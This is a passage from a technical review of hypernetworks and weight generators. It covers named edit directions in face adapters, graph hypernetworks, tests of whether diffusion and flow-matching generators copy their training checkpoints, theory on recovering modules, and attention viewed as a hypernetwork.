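The components are hard to name. Moving along the first changes age, hair colour and hairstyle together. The second changes gender and complexion, and the third changes age, complexion and facial hair.

To find a direction for a single attribute, Dravid and colleagues used the labels. They described each adapter by its first 1,000 coefficients and fitted a linear classifier, which looks for the flat boundary that best separates, say, the faces with beards from those without. The direction n at right angles to this boundary is the beard direction. They edit an adapter by moving it along n:

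θ_edited = θ + αn

where α sets the strength of the edit. They found directions for gender, chubbiness, narrow eyes, goatees, bangs and other labelled attributes, and could apply several to the same face. Because the edit changes the model and not just one picture, the new beard appears in every later image of that person, even in a painting.

They measured three of the edits on people whose adapters they had left out of the collection. Alternatives included putting the attribute in the prompt and using Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter for an attribute from contrasting prompts. In the table, "likeness" is how well the person's identity survives the edit (higher is better), and "change" is how much the whole picture differs afterwards (lower is better).

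| Edit | Measure | Prompt | Concept Sliders | Weight direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Likeness | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gender | Change | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Chubby | Likeness | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | Change | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Narrow eyes | Likeness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Narrow eyes | Change | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

An edit that changed almost nothing would also do well on these two measures, so the change in the attribute has to be measured separately. Dravid and colleagues did this by scoring the edited pictures against a caption naming the attribute. The weight direction scored 4.13 for gender, ahead of 3.50 for Concept Sliders and 1.98 for the prompt. For chubbiness it was level with Concept Sliders. For narrow eyes all three scores were below 1, and they warn that captions can be too coarse for such details. They also showed edited pictures to 25 people,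 who preferred the weight direction to Concept Sliders in 71.6 per cent of comparisons and to the prompt in 87.2 per cent.

The names come from the people who labelled the photographs. The method can find a direction for an attribute they labelled, but it can't name whatever else varies between the adapters. It also picks up correlations in the data, so if most of the men in the collection have beards, the gender direction will tend to add a beard. Dravid and colleagues found that the directions for attributes such as "male" and "beard" overlapped less as they added more adapters. The number of components matters too. With only 100, the goatee direction relied partly on skin colour, and with 10,000 it could also change eye colour or clothes.

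They repeated the method with 120 adapters for dog breeds and 197 for types of car, and showed examples in which a golden retriever grows larger and a van becomes a sports car. Finding a boundary with so few adapters proves little, because a flat boundary in 119 dimensions can separate almost any 120 points however they are labeled, so the evidence for these directions is the edited pictures.

### What a named direction explains

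A named direction lets people predict how adding it to an adapter will change the pictures. Someone who adds the beard direction, for example, can expect a beard even on a face that nobody has tested. The learned codes for image classifiers did not allow such predictions.

The result also contrasts with Text-to-LoRA, where adapters for tasks with similar descriptions did not have similar weights. The face adapters all do the same kind of job, which probably makes them easier to compare. Their low rank may also help, because at rank 1 the only way to change the factors without changing their product is to multiply one by a number and divide the other by it.

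Even so, the beard direction is not a fixed change to the network. Dravid and colleagues add it to the factors, but the network uses their product. If n_B and n_A are the parts of the direction that apply to B and A, the new product is

(B + αn_B)(A + αn_A) = BA + α(n_B A + Bn_A) + α²n_B n_A

The middle term contains the person's own A and B. For example, suppose A and B are single numbers and the direction raises B from 2 to 3. The weight rises by 4 for a person whose A is 4, and by 5 for a person whose A is 5. The same direction therefore changes different people's weights differently, even though the visible result has the same name.

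The name also doesn't explain how the model draws the beard. The adapters change only the query and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Queries determine which words of the prompt influence each region of the picture, and values determine what those words contribute. This tells a researcher where to look, but not how the frozen layers turn the altered contributions into a beard.

Dravid and colleagues have some evidence about when an edit acts. In one test, they used the original adapter for the early denoising steps and then switched to the edited one. An early switch worked better for large changes to a face, and a later one was enough for fine details. Switching later also preserved more of the original picture, including the face of a dog beside the man, but weakened the edit. This fits the usual course of denoising, in which layout appears before details. To explain the beard,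 researchers would still have to trace the altered values through the later layers to find which ones produce the hair.

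## Generating complete parameter sets, and tests for copied checkpoints

Some generators produce every weight of the target network instead of just an adapter, so there is no frozen base model to explain. Researchers train these generators in two ways. A graph hypernetwork takes the target's architecture as input and learns from the task loss. Generative models learn from collections of saved checkpoints and may just reproduce them.

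### Reading the architecture as a graph

Ha and colleagues' hypernetwork produces weights for one architecture, and engineers have to retrain it for each new one, as *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) points out. This was a problem for Zhang, Ren and Urtasun, who wanted to compare many architectures without training each one (*Graph HyperNetworks for Neural Architecture Search*, 2018).

*Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures* (Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that receives the architecture as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a convolution, and each arrow shows where the operation's output goes. Each node has a code, a list of 32 numbers, which at first identifies only its type of operation. The nodes then exchange messages along the arrows, first in the order in which the network would run them and then in reverse, so each code also reflects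 the surrounding operations. A small hypernetwork, shared by all nodes, turns each code into the weights for that operation. Because operations need different numbers of weights, the system reshapes and slices the output to fit.

Zhang and colleagues trained the generator end-to-end. At each step, they drew a random architecture, generated its weights, measured the task loss and used the chain rule to update the generator. They then generated weights for 1,000 random architectures, ranked the architectures by accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, and trained the ten best in the ordinary way, so the generated weights only had to be good enough for ranking. The ten best, with about five million weights each, averaged 95.7 per cent accuracy, against 94.6 per cent for ten architectures picked at random.

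*Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien, 2023) trains a generator on architectures drawn from a collection of a million. At each step, the generator predicts weights for several architectures, which all classify the same batch of images. But Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MoEGen, write in *Generative Modeling of Weights* that weights from such hypernetworks often perform worse than ordinary trained weights. Engineers therefore use these weights mainly to compare architectures and to start further training.

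The input to a graph hypernetwork is exact and easy to read, but it explains very little. It lists the operations and how they connect, which an engineer also knows about any ordinary network. It contains no information about the task, because the generator learned the task in training.

### Generators trained on checkpoints

The other route treats trained networks as examples, much as an image generator treats photographs.

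| Generator | Input | Training examples | Largest complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | Random code, close to the codes of good checkpoints | Small image classifiers from separate runs | About 2,900 weights |
| G.pt | A network's weights and the loss wanted | Millions of checkpoints from tens of thousands of runs | Under 10,000 |
| HyperDiffusion | Random noise | Networks that each store one 3D shape | About 37,000 |
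| P-diff | Random noise | 300 checkpoints from one run | About 11,000 |
| RPG | Random noise and a code for one checkpoint | 50 checkpoints from fine-tuning one network | 197.8 million |

Hyper-Representations uses an autoencoder, which compresses each checkpoint into a short code and learns to rebuild the checkpoint from it. The system makes a new network by drawing a code from the region where the best checkpoints lie and decoding it. The other four are diffusion models that produce weights instead of pictures. P-diff works with compressed codes. Its main experiment covers only two small layers of an 18-layer image classifier, about 2,000 numbers.

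*Scaling Up Parameter Generation* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RPG, a recurrent diffusion generator that produces much larger networks by splitting their weights into pieces of several thousand numbers. A recurrent network processes the positions in order, passing information from each piece to the next, and a diffusion model then generates every piece. The pieces have to fit together. When Wang and colleagues swapped half the layers between two image classifiers that were each about 90 per cent accurate, the resulting hybrid was only 45.8 per cent accurate. When no information passed between pieces, RPG's networks did no better than guessing.

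The largest network RPG generated, the image classifier ConvNeXt-Large, recognised 85.8 per cent of test images in the best of ten attempts, the same as the original. But a perfect copy would also score the same, so it is impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a network is new or copied.

### Distance to the nearest checkpoint

Zeng and colleagues tested whether Hyper-Representations, G.pt, HyperDiffusion and p-diff copy their training checkpoints. For each generated network, they measured the Euclidean distance between its weights and those of the closest training checkpoint. They compared this with the distance from each training checkpoint to its nearest neighbour among the others.

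The researchers also checked for copies that a direct comparison with the training checkpoints would miss. G.pt trains on networks with reordered neurons, so they tried every order when looking for a match. The autoencoder in Hyper-Representations rebuilds checkpoints poorly, so they compared that method's new networks with the rebuilt checkpoints rather than the originals.

| Generator | Generated network to nearest checkpoint | Checkpoint to nearest other checkpoint |
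|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 8.1 | 50.0 |
| G.pt | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| HyperDiffusion | 7.0 | 109.5 |
| P-diff | 5.4 | 0.3 |

These figures are averages. For HyperDiffusion, 94.4 per cent of generated networks were within a distance of 10 of some training checkpoint, while the training checkpoints were all at least 50 apart. A network from a new training run would almost certainly have been much farther from any of them. The gap is far smaller for G.pt.

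P-diff seems to be an exception only because its checkpoints are so close together. All 300 come from consecutive steps of a single training run, so each has a near-twin one step away, and P-diff's outputs are farther from the checkpoints than the checkpoints are from one another. The outputs' distance of 5.4 from the checkpoints is still short compared with the average of 44.1 between nearest neighbours among 20 classifiers of the same kind, which Zeng and colleagues trained from separate random starts.

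Networks with similar weights can behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs. The aeroplanes from HyperDiffusion matched those of the nearest training networks except in small details such as the edges of the wings. Classifiers from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their nearest checkpoint on 98.5 per cent of test images, while neighbouring checkpoints agreed with each other on only 75.6 per cent. The corresponding figures for G.pt, 98.2 and 97.9 per cent, provide little evidence, because two networks that are both about 94.5 per cent accurate must agree on at least 89 per cent of the images.

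### Shared errors, noise and averages

Looking only at mistakes avoids this problem with accurate networks. Zeng and colleagues used a measure from the p-diff paper:

error overlap = (images both networks get wrong) / (images at least one gets wrong)

If one network misclassifies 100 images and another misclassifies 80, with 60 images in common, their overlap is the 60 shared errors divided by the 120 images that at least one network gets wrong, or 0.5. Each generated classifier's score is its highest overlap with any training checkpoint, so a lower score suggests a more novel network. For HyperDiffusion, which generates shapes, the test uses the distance between shapes instead.

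Making a network worse is an easy way to lower the overlap, so Zeng and colleagues compared the generated networks with a simple baseline, training checkpoints with random noise added to their weights. They adjusted the noise until the noisy copies were about as novel as the generated networks, then compared performance. The noisy copies of G.pt's and Hyper-Representations' checkpoints were often at least as accurate as the generated networks. For HyperDiffusion, the quality of the shapes did not differ significantly.

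P-diff did beat the noise, and its networks were more accurate than its training checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues noticed that its generated weights clustered around the averages of the training weights. Averaging several fine-tuned versions of one network is known to improve accuracy, so they tried two simple substitutes for p-diff. One averaged 16 of the 300 checkpoints, chosen at random. The other drew each weight at random from a bell curve fitted to that weight's values in the checkpoints. Both gave about the same accuracy and error overlap as p-diff.

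An average can easily be farther from every checkpoint than the checkpoints are from their neighbours. If 300 people stand shoulder to shoulder in a circle, a person in the middle is several metres from everyone, although nothing about that position is new. The comparison with averages covers only the two small layers that p-diff generated. Zeng and colleagues trained p-diff themselves because no trained version was available.

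They then tried remedies that reduce copying in image generators, such as shorter training, larger and smaller generators, and random disturbances during training. None made the outputs much more novel without making them worse. Removing layers from G.pt raised the distance from 2.3 to 3.7, about the distance between separate training runs, but accuracy fell from 94.0 to 86.6 per cent.

The number of examples doesn't fully explain the copying. HyperDiffusion copied after training on 2,749 networks, but an image generator trained on the same number of flower photographs produced new flowers. The image generator did copy when trained on only 100 or 500 photographs. Weights may need more examples because they vary in more independent ways. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 photographs vary along about 19 dimensions, while the weights of small classifiers trained on them vary along about 89. Zeng and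 colleagues say it is unclear whether this difference causes the copying.

### Different weights, same network

Another difficulty, which also arises in reconstruction training, is that reordering the hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not the network's behaviour. Two hidden layers of ten neurons each can be ordered in about 13 trillion ways.

Scaling weights gives further versions of a network that compute the same function. Many networks use the function tanh, for which tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). Reversing the signs of all the weights into a tanh neuron, including its offset, therefore reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of the weights out of it cancels the change. Layers followed by batch normalisation, which divides each value by its typical spread, have infinitely many equivalent versions, because multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number does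 not change the result, as Han and colleagues explain.

The obvious remedy, augmenting the training data with reordered copies of each network, failed when Zeng and colleagues tried it on HyperDiffusion. With one reordered copy of every network added, HyperDiffusion stopped producing recognisable shapes, even with twice as many passes through the data. With three or more copies, the training failed to converge. Image generators do benefit from a similar form of augmentation that uses mirrored photographs.

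Hyper-Representations and G.pt both used reordered networks in training but still copied training checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder in Hyper-Representations had learned that neuron order doesn't matter. They reordered a network's neurons and had the autoencoder rebuild both the original and the reordered version. The two rebuilt networks should have behaved identically, but their accuracy differed by 6.0 percentage points on average, about half the 12.7-point difference between unrelated networks in the collection. Their error overlap was 0.62 instead of 1. Flipping signs instead of reordering neurons reduced the overlap to 0.19.

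Augmentation probably fails because an ordinary generator has no built-in way to treat two orderings of a network as the same network. It has to learn each reordered copy as a separate, distant set of numbers. Eight versions of a network also cover a negligible share of the 13 trillion possible orderings.

### When the input is an index

HyperDiffusion takes random noise as input, but in practice the noise mostly selects a stored network. Zeng and colleagues generated 20,000 networks and matched each with its nearest training checkpoint. All but 129 of the 2,749 checkpoints were the nearest match for at least one generated network. Choosing among 2,749 checkpoints takes less than 12 bits, so a short index could serve the same purpose as the noise. G.pt's coverage was less complete, with 4,872 of 10,228 checkpoints unmatched after 50,000 samples.

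These generators are also much larger than the collections they copy from.

| Generator | Generator parameters | Numbers in the saved checkpoints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 223 million | 7.1 million | 31 |
| G.pt | 378 million | 81 million | 5 |
| HyperDiffusion | 1.4 billion | 101 million | 14 |
| P-diff | 9.6 million | 0.6 million | 16 |

The total for G.pt includes only the last checkpoint of each run, though G.pt trained on many more. For HyperDiffusion, a file of all the checkpoints plus a 12-bit number to select one would be a much shorter description than the generator and its input.

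When a generator stores its training examples and reproduces them, its input identifies which stored network it will output but explains little about how that network works. The copy is as opaque as the original checkpoint, which came from ordinary training. An investigator can find the matching checkpoint and study it instead, along with its training record. If anyone has already explained that checkpoint, the explanation should largely apply to the copy. Understanding the copy doesn't require explaining the generator's 1.4 billion parameters.

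Wang and colleagues index each of RPG's 50 training checkpoints with an input code, a single 1 among zeros, much like the task numbers that worked for Text-to-LoRA's nine copied adapters. They write that an existing checkpoint's code serves to "replicate or perturb known parameter configurations". The codes are meant to handle reordered neurons. When the checkpoints came from three or ten separate runs, RPG failed without the codes and almost matched the originals with them. The codes apparently let RPG distinguish the runs without having to learn what they had in common.

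For ConvNeXt-Large, RPG has about 3.3 billion parameters, a third of the 9.9 billion in the 50 checkpoints combined. But the checkpoints all come from fine-tuning the same network. If they differ only slightly, storing one in full and the other 49 as differences from it might take less space than RPG.

Zeng and colleagues did not test task-trained hypernetworks, which they distinguished from the methods they studied. These hypernetworks, which include graph hypernetworks, never receive finished weights, so they have no checkpoints to copy. A task-trained hypernetwork could still store one solution per task and use its input to choose among them, and the nearest-checkpoint test would not detect this.

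### Tasks without a stored network

RPG's codes can also describe what a network should do. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used codes of ten digits, one for each CIFAR-10 class. If a code has a 1 for "ship" and "truck" and a 0 for every other class, its network should output yes for pictures of ships and trucks and no for other pictures. This gives 1,022 tasks, excluding the two where the answer is always the same. They trained RPG on networks for 1,002 of these tasks and generated networks for the other 20.

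The generated networks averaged 90.0 per cent on these 20 tasks, and networks trained directly on them averaged 97.2 per cent. The 90.0 per cent is weaker evidence against copying than it first appears, because nearly every code that differs from a held-out one by a single digit was in the training set. A copy of the network for one of these neighbouring codes would be about 97 per cent correct on nine classes and almost always wrong on the tenth, or about 88 per cent correct overall. The generated networks' average is only slightly better than that, and on four tasks they did worse.

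The results for individual classes are more convincing. On one held-out task, Wang and colleagues report that the generated network scored 94.4 per cent overall and 85.4 per cent on its worst class. A network copied from a neighbouring task would have scored close to zero on one class, so RPG must have combined what it learned from several tasks. Some held-out tasks also reached 95 or 96 per cent, which is higher than a single copied network could score.

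In this experiment the input code is more than an index, because anyone who knows the order of the classes can read it and predict which pictures the network will accept, even for a task that RPG never trained on. But the code contains no information about how the network recognises a ship.

### DeepWeightFlow

*DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern about copying by training its generator on networks from separate random starts, usually 100 of them, instead of checkpoints from one run. The generator makes complete networks with up to about 118 million weights.

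Their method, flow matching, learns how to move from noise to trained weights. Training pairs a list of random numbers w₀ with a trained network w₁ and picks a point on the straight line between them:

w_t = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. The generator receives w_t and t and has to predict the direction of travel, w₁ − w₀. If a weight starts at 0.2 and its trained value is 1.0, the halfway point is 0.6 and the correct answer is 0.8. To make a new network, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

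The input is therefore as long as the output, with one random number for every weight.

A generator that minimised this loss perfectly would produce only the saved networks, because every line in the training data ends at one of them. It can produce new networks only by fitting the data imperfectly. Random errors amount to adding noise, so the generator needs to be designed so that its errors lead to other good networks.

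Gupta and colleagues tested for copying using networks that classify handwritten digits. In a plot of accuracy against error overlap, the generated networks lay apart from the training networks, but in the same region as training networks with a little noise added. They then measured the overlap between the generated networks and the noisy ones, found it was low, and concluded that the generated networks are not noisy copies. But low overlap doesn't rule out noisy copying, since two copies of one network with different noise can also differ from each other.

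To save memory, Gupta and colleagues first reduce the larger networks by principal component analysis, the method that Dravid and colleagues applied to face adapters. A hundred saved networks have at most 99 components, so each generated network is their average plus a mixture of those components, which makes it a weighted combination of the saved networks. Averages of separately trained networks usually work badly unless someone first puts their neurons in matching order. Yet for an 18-layer image classifier, the generated networks scored 93.5 per cent without this alignment, close to the originals' 94.5. One explanation is that each combination consists almost entirely of one saved network, which would make it nearly a copy.

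### A generator that ignores neuron order

In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026), Piven, Eitan and colleagues retested DeepWeightFlow on collections of 100 to 50,000 small networks for a tabular dataset. With small collections, the networks it generated were accurate but almost identical to saved ones. With a collection of 10,000 digit classifiers, the generated networks were no better than guessing, and aligning the neurons beforehand raised accuracy only to 72.9 per cent.

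Their own system combines flow matching with a graph in which each neuron is a node and each weight belongs to a connection. The generator applies the same rules to all neurons in a hidden layer, so reordering the neurons in its input only reorders its output in the same way. It treats all 13 trillion reordered versions of a small network alike without needing any of them as extra training examples. Piven and colleagues prove that aligning the training networks can't change the expected loss, and in a test, alignment made almost no difference to the results.

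They also extend the test for copying beyond accuracy and error overlap by measuring how closely a network's weights match those of the most similar training network, after reordering its neurons for the best fit. A similarity of 1 means the weights are the same up to an overall scale. The table includes SANE, a successor to Hyper-Representations.

| Digit classifiers | Accuracy | Highest error overlap | Highest weight similarity |
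|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | 95.9% | 0.559 | 0.557 |
| Training networks with added noise | 92.2% | 0.403 | 0.971 |
| SANE | 93.9% | 0.470 | 0.941 |
| Piven and colleagues | 94.4% | 0.469 | 0.553 |

The noisy copies share fewer errors with the training networks than separately trained networks do, although their weights are nearly the same, so a copy can look new when judged by error overlap alone. SANE's networks are accurate and pass the error test, but comparing weights shows that they are close copies. The networks from Piven and colleagues' generator are about as far from the training networks as another training run would be. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, where weight similarity was 0.630, compared with 0.609 for separate runs, though accuracy was 4.3 points lower than that of the training networks.

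The weight measure corrects for the order of neurons but not for flipped signs or rescaled neurons, so it could miss some copies altered in these ways. Another experiment is harder to explain by copying. Piven and colleagues trained one generator on 100,000 networks, covering 20 tabular tasks and 16 architectures, and then used it to generate networks with hidden layers half as wide or one and a half times as wide. The training collection had no networks of those sizes, so the generator could not have copied one whole. The narrow networks averaged 79.0 per cent and the wide ones 82.4 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent at the original sizes.

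The generator can also interpolate between two training conditions. Piven and colleagues trained it on networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, setting its input to 0 for networks trained on Californians and 1 for those trained on Puerto Ricans. At input values around 0.5, which were not used in training, single generated networks did about as well in both places as the combined outputs of two networks, one from each place. Someone who knows the input value can roughly predict where a generated network will do well, but not which facts about a person it relies on.

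These results are so far for small networks, and Piven and colleagues did not test the generator on new tasks. The generator takes as input the architecture, a label for the task or place, and one random number per weight. The generated networks don't closely match any saved network, so an investigator can't use a checkpoint and its training record and would have to start from the generated weights.

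## What has been learned by examining trained generators

When a generated network matches no stored checkpoint, a researcher can study either its weights or the generator that produced them. Linear generators are the easiest to study, because a researcher can list everything they can produce.

### Reading a linear generator

Ha and colleagues' MNIST generator starts from a fixed kernel, P_0, and adds four fixed patterns, P_1 to P_4, each multiplied by one of the code's four numbers, z_1 to z_4. Running the generator five times is enough to recover P_0 and all four patterns. With the whole code at zero, it outputs P_0. With z_1 at 1 and the rest at zero, it outputs P_0 + P_1, and subtracting P_0 leaves P_1. Three more runs give the other patterns in the same way. P_0 and the four patterns determine every kernel the generator can make.

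The researcher can then strengthen one pattern at a time and observe how the target network's output changes. Because of the relabelling described earlier, these four patterns are only one of many equally good sets of directions on the plane. Testing them separately can also miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose the target network is y = max(0, θx) and the generator is θ = −3 + 2z_1 + 2z_2. For x = 1, the code (0, 0) gives an output of 0. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give θ = −1 and the same output of 0, so neither pattern seems to have any effect, but the code (1, 1) gives θ = 1 and an output of 1.

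In a nonlinear generator, the patterns change with the code. A researcher can compute the derivative ∂θ/∂z, which measures how each weight responds to a small change in each number of the code. Text-to-LoRA computes 64 numbers from each description and generates 3.4 million weights, so there are 218 million derivatives per description. These derivatives are valid only near the code at which they were computed. If θ = 1 + 5·max(0, z − 2), the derivative at z = 1 is zero, even though raising z to 4 changes the weight from 1 to 11.

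Part of a nonlinear generator may still be readable. Text-to-LoRA's output head is linear, so each of the 512 numbers entering it adds a fixed pattern to the adapter's factors. Researchers could list those patterns, but the earlier, nonlinear layers determine which mixtures of them occur.

### Recovering modules from a known teacher

A list of patterns is more useful if the patterns correspond to real components of the tasks. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) worked out when training finds such patterns, using tasks whose hidden structure they controlled.

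A linear hypernetwork called the teacher defines the tasks. It has M weight patterns, called modules, and mixes them to form the first layer of a small target network:

W(z) = z_1 Θ_1 + z_2 Θ_2 + … + z_M Θ_M

f(x) = a · ψ(W(z)x)

Here ψ is the activation function and a is a list of output weights shared by all tasks. Each task has its own code z, with only a few nonzero entries. A second linear hypernetwork, the student, receives the inputs and the teacher's outputs but not z. Gradient descent fits a separate student code to each task, while training adjusts the student's modules across all the tasks.

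Schug and colleagues prove that a student that matches the teacher perfectly on the training tasks will also match it on every other mixture of modules, provided that:

- every module appears in at least one training task;
- no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest;
- the student has the same number of modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

The proof also assumes unlimited data for each task, inputs that cover the whole input space, and some technical conditions. A student that succeeds in this way recovers the teacher's modules up to a linear change, so each of its modules is a mixture of the teacher's. Its neurons may also be in a different order or have some signs reversed. The linear change is unavoidable without further assumptions, because relabelling the code leaves every answer the same.

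To illustrate the second condition, Schug and colleagues consider a teacher with six modules and training tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. The student has seen every module but will probably fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. No training task links the first three modules to the last three, so the student may have stored the two groups with their neurons in different orders.

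For example, suppose that module 1 gives a hidden neuron a weight of 2 and module 6 gives the same neuron a weight of −1. For x = 1, with ψ(u) = max(0, u), the teacher computes max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. A student that has stored module 6's weight at a different neuron computes max(0, 2) + max(0, −1) = 2, although it would match the teacher if either module were used alone.

Adding tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 forces the student to use a consistent order. According to the theorem, three random tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in total, are then almost certain to determine the student's answers for every mixture of the six modules. In general, the number of tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

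The third condition rules out memorising. A student with more modules than training tasks could fit every task perfectly by using a separate module for each, without learning anything about what the tasks share. HypeLoRA's generator has similar excess capacity.

In experiments, a student slightly larger than its teacher recovered the modules better than one of the same size, because it was easier to train. When tasks could only switch modules on or off, recovery became noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden neurons and twice its modules, but extra size did no apparent harm when tasks could mix the modules in any proportion.

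Schug and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the teacher generated several layers and the student saw only limited data. They trained a linear decoder to predict the teacher's code from the student's and tested it on new combinations of modules. The predictions were nearly perfect when the training tasks included every module and connected them. They were worse when one module was missing, and worse still when the modules were disconnected. Nonlinear hypernetworks gave similar results, although nothing in their design requires a linear relation between the two codes.

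Hypernetworks also solved the new combinations, whereas ANIL and MAML, two standard methods for learning from related tasks, failed. But the hypernetworks did worse when a new task combined more modules than any training task had.

These tests favour hypernetworks to some extent, because a hypernetwork generated the tasks. Schug and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on predicting the value of actions for an agent that collects coloured objects. The agent's hidden preferences are the sum of up to three of eight components. Hypernetworks predicted these values more accurately than ANIL and MAML did when the preferences were combined in new ways. Training on disconnected groups of preferences increased the hypernetworks' error, even though the number of combinations was about the same.

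This is the best evidence so far that training can give a generator's code a meaning that researchers can check. The check was possible because the researchers knew the true components, which nobody knows for a generator of language-model adapters. Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that gradient descent will find the perfect solution that the theorem assumes, and they leave the interpretability of the modules to future research. In the tests closest to the theorem, the teacher's modules were random weights, so a student could recover them exactly without anyone knowing what the modules do.

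### Attention scores as a code

A hypernetwork of this linear kind is already present in ordinary transformers, as Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, show by rearranging a formula. An attention layer updates each token with information from the other tokens. It has several heads, and each head h gives every pair of tokens a score, a_h, for how much token q takes from token k. The head multiplies token k's activations x_k by two matrices of its own, V_h and then O_h. The layer's output for token q is the sum over all heads and all tokens k:

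Σ_k Σ_h a_h O_h V_h x_k

Grouping the terms by pair of tokens gives one weight matrix for each pair:

W = a_1 O_1 V_1 + a_2 O_2 V_2 + … + a_H O_H V_H

The scores are the code, one number per head, and each product O_h V_h is a fixed pattern. If a layer has two heads whose patterns are the single numbers 3 and −1, scores of 0.5 and 0.2 generate a weight of 1.3, and scores of 0.1 and 0.9 generate −0.6.

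This is only another way to write the same sum, so it doesn't show whether the code means anything. To find out, Schug and colleagues trained small transformers on two kinds of task with known components.

One kind of task uses logic on numbers between 0 and 1, where "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not x" is 1 − x. A term joins all the variables with "and", and each variable may be negated, so four variables allow 16 terms. Each task joins a few of these terms with "or". The transformer receives worked examples and has to compute the answer for a new input.

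The other kind, called SRAVEN, is a numerical version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels, and each panel contains four numbers. The numbers change along each row according to rules such as addition, and the transformer has to supply the last panel. For both kinds, the tests used combinations of terms or rules that did not occur in training.

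Schug and colleagues recorded the code with which the final token attends to itself and trained a simple classifier to predict the terms or rules from it. The classifier also worked on the new combinations. They report the classifier's scores only in charts, but describe the code in the later layers as "strongly predictive" of the SRAVEN rule. In the early layers, the codes tended to group by the size of the numbers in the puzzle instead.

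The classifier's success shows that the code contains information about the rule. But any network that solves these puzzles has to distinguish the rules somewhere, so the code could contain this information without controlling which operation the layer performs. In one version of the transformer, the codes for addition and subtraction were very similar, so the code alone may not determine which of the two the network performs. Schug and colleagues suggest that the network may use one code for both and reverse the sign of a number.

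They have some evidence that the code affects performance. With a single head, the code is one number that can only rescale one pattern, and accuracy on new combinations fell noticeably. They also designed a stronger version of the mechanism, called HYLA. It starts from linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that makes the scores add up to one. It then generates two layers of weights from the code, puts a nonlinear function between them, and normalises the code across the heads. The table gives results on new combinations, with the standard error over three runs.

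| Attention | Logic task, R² × 100 | SRAVEN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (softmax) | 63.3 ± 2.3 | 56.6 ± 1.1% |
| Linear | 59.9 ± 5.2 | 56.3 ± 1.1% |
| HYLA | 81.1 ± 7.8 | 69.1 ± 1.9% |
| HYLA without normalisation | 81.3 ± 7.9 | 62.5 ± 5.7% |
| HYLA without the nonlinear function | 84.5 ± 5.3 | 56.5 ± 0.2% |
| HYLA without either | 79.4 ± 7.4 | 56.3 ± 1.4% |

Schug and colleagues conclude that HYLA needs both the nonlinear function and the normalisation. This fits the SRAVEN results, but removing either or both made no clear difference on the logic task. Without either, HYLA differs from linear attention only in using the code twice, which seems to account for most of the gain on that task. Both results suggest that a more powerful generator helps with new combinations, though for different reasons.

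A more direct test would be to copy the code for one rule into a puzzle that requires another. If the network then applied the first rule, the code would be controlling the operation. Schug and colleagues studied only models they trained from scratch, so it is also unclear whether large pretrained models have such codes.

### Generators of language-model adapters

Researchers seem to have done very little to explain how the generators of language-model adapters work internally. A search of recent preprints for mechanistic interpretability of such hypernetworks returned nine papers from 2025 and 2026, none of which appeared to trace a circuit (a set of connected parts that performs one computation) inside a generator. This one search could easily have missed relevant work, but Chauhan and colleagues also listed interpretability among the open problems for hypernetworks in 2024, and *LatentSkill*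 (2026) points out that the paper on one earlier adapter generator did not analyse the structure of the generated weights.

Most of the evidence comes from the generators' outputs. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports that adapters generated by Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE were concentrated in fewer directions than adapters trained directly on the same passages. Any weight change BA can be split into separate directions, each with a strength, and the squared strengths measure how much of the change lies in each. If a change has two directions with strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger one accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent, of the change.

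Adapters generated from different documents also resembled one another more than directly trained adapters did, and SHINE's were especially similar. The resemblance remained after *Latent Merger* scaled all the adapters to the same size. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that CLIK can perform well even when 93 per cent of its adapter is the same for every document.

There are at least two possible reasons for the shared direction. It may contain a general skill, such as answering questions from memory, or it may be a side effect of using one output layer for every document. Researchers could test these by subtracting the average adapter from a generated one and checking whether the model loses the document's information or only answers in a worse form.

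*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) examines a hypernetwork that reads a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and generates a specialist network for it. Each puzzle comes from ARC-1D and transforms a row of coloured cells, for example by mirroring it. The structure of the generated weights was related to the transformations. When the hypernetwork also received a task number, it did better on familiar transformations but worse on new ones. So the number made it more likely to recognise tasks instead of working out what to do from the examples.

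The hypernetwork had seen mirroring and filling separately, but it had more trouble with test puzzles that required both. Exact solutions emerged more clearly for entirely new transformations. The theorem about connected modules may explain this, because Schug and colleagues also found that hypernetworks combined modules poorly when each training task used only one. The comparison is loose, since doing two operations in sequence is different from adding two sets of weights.

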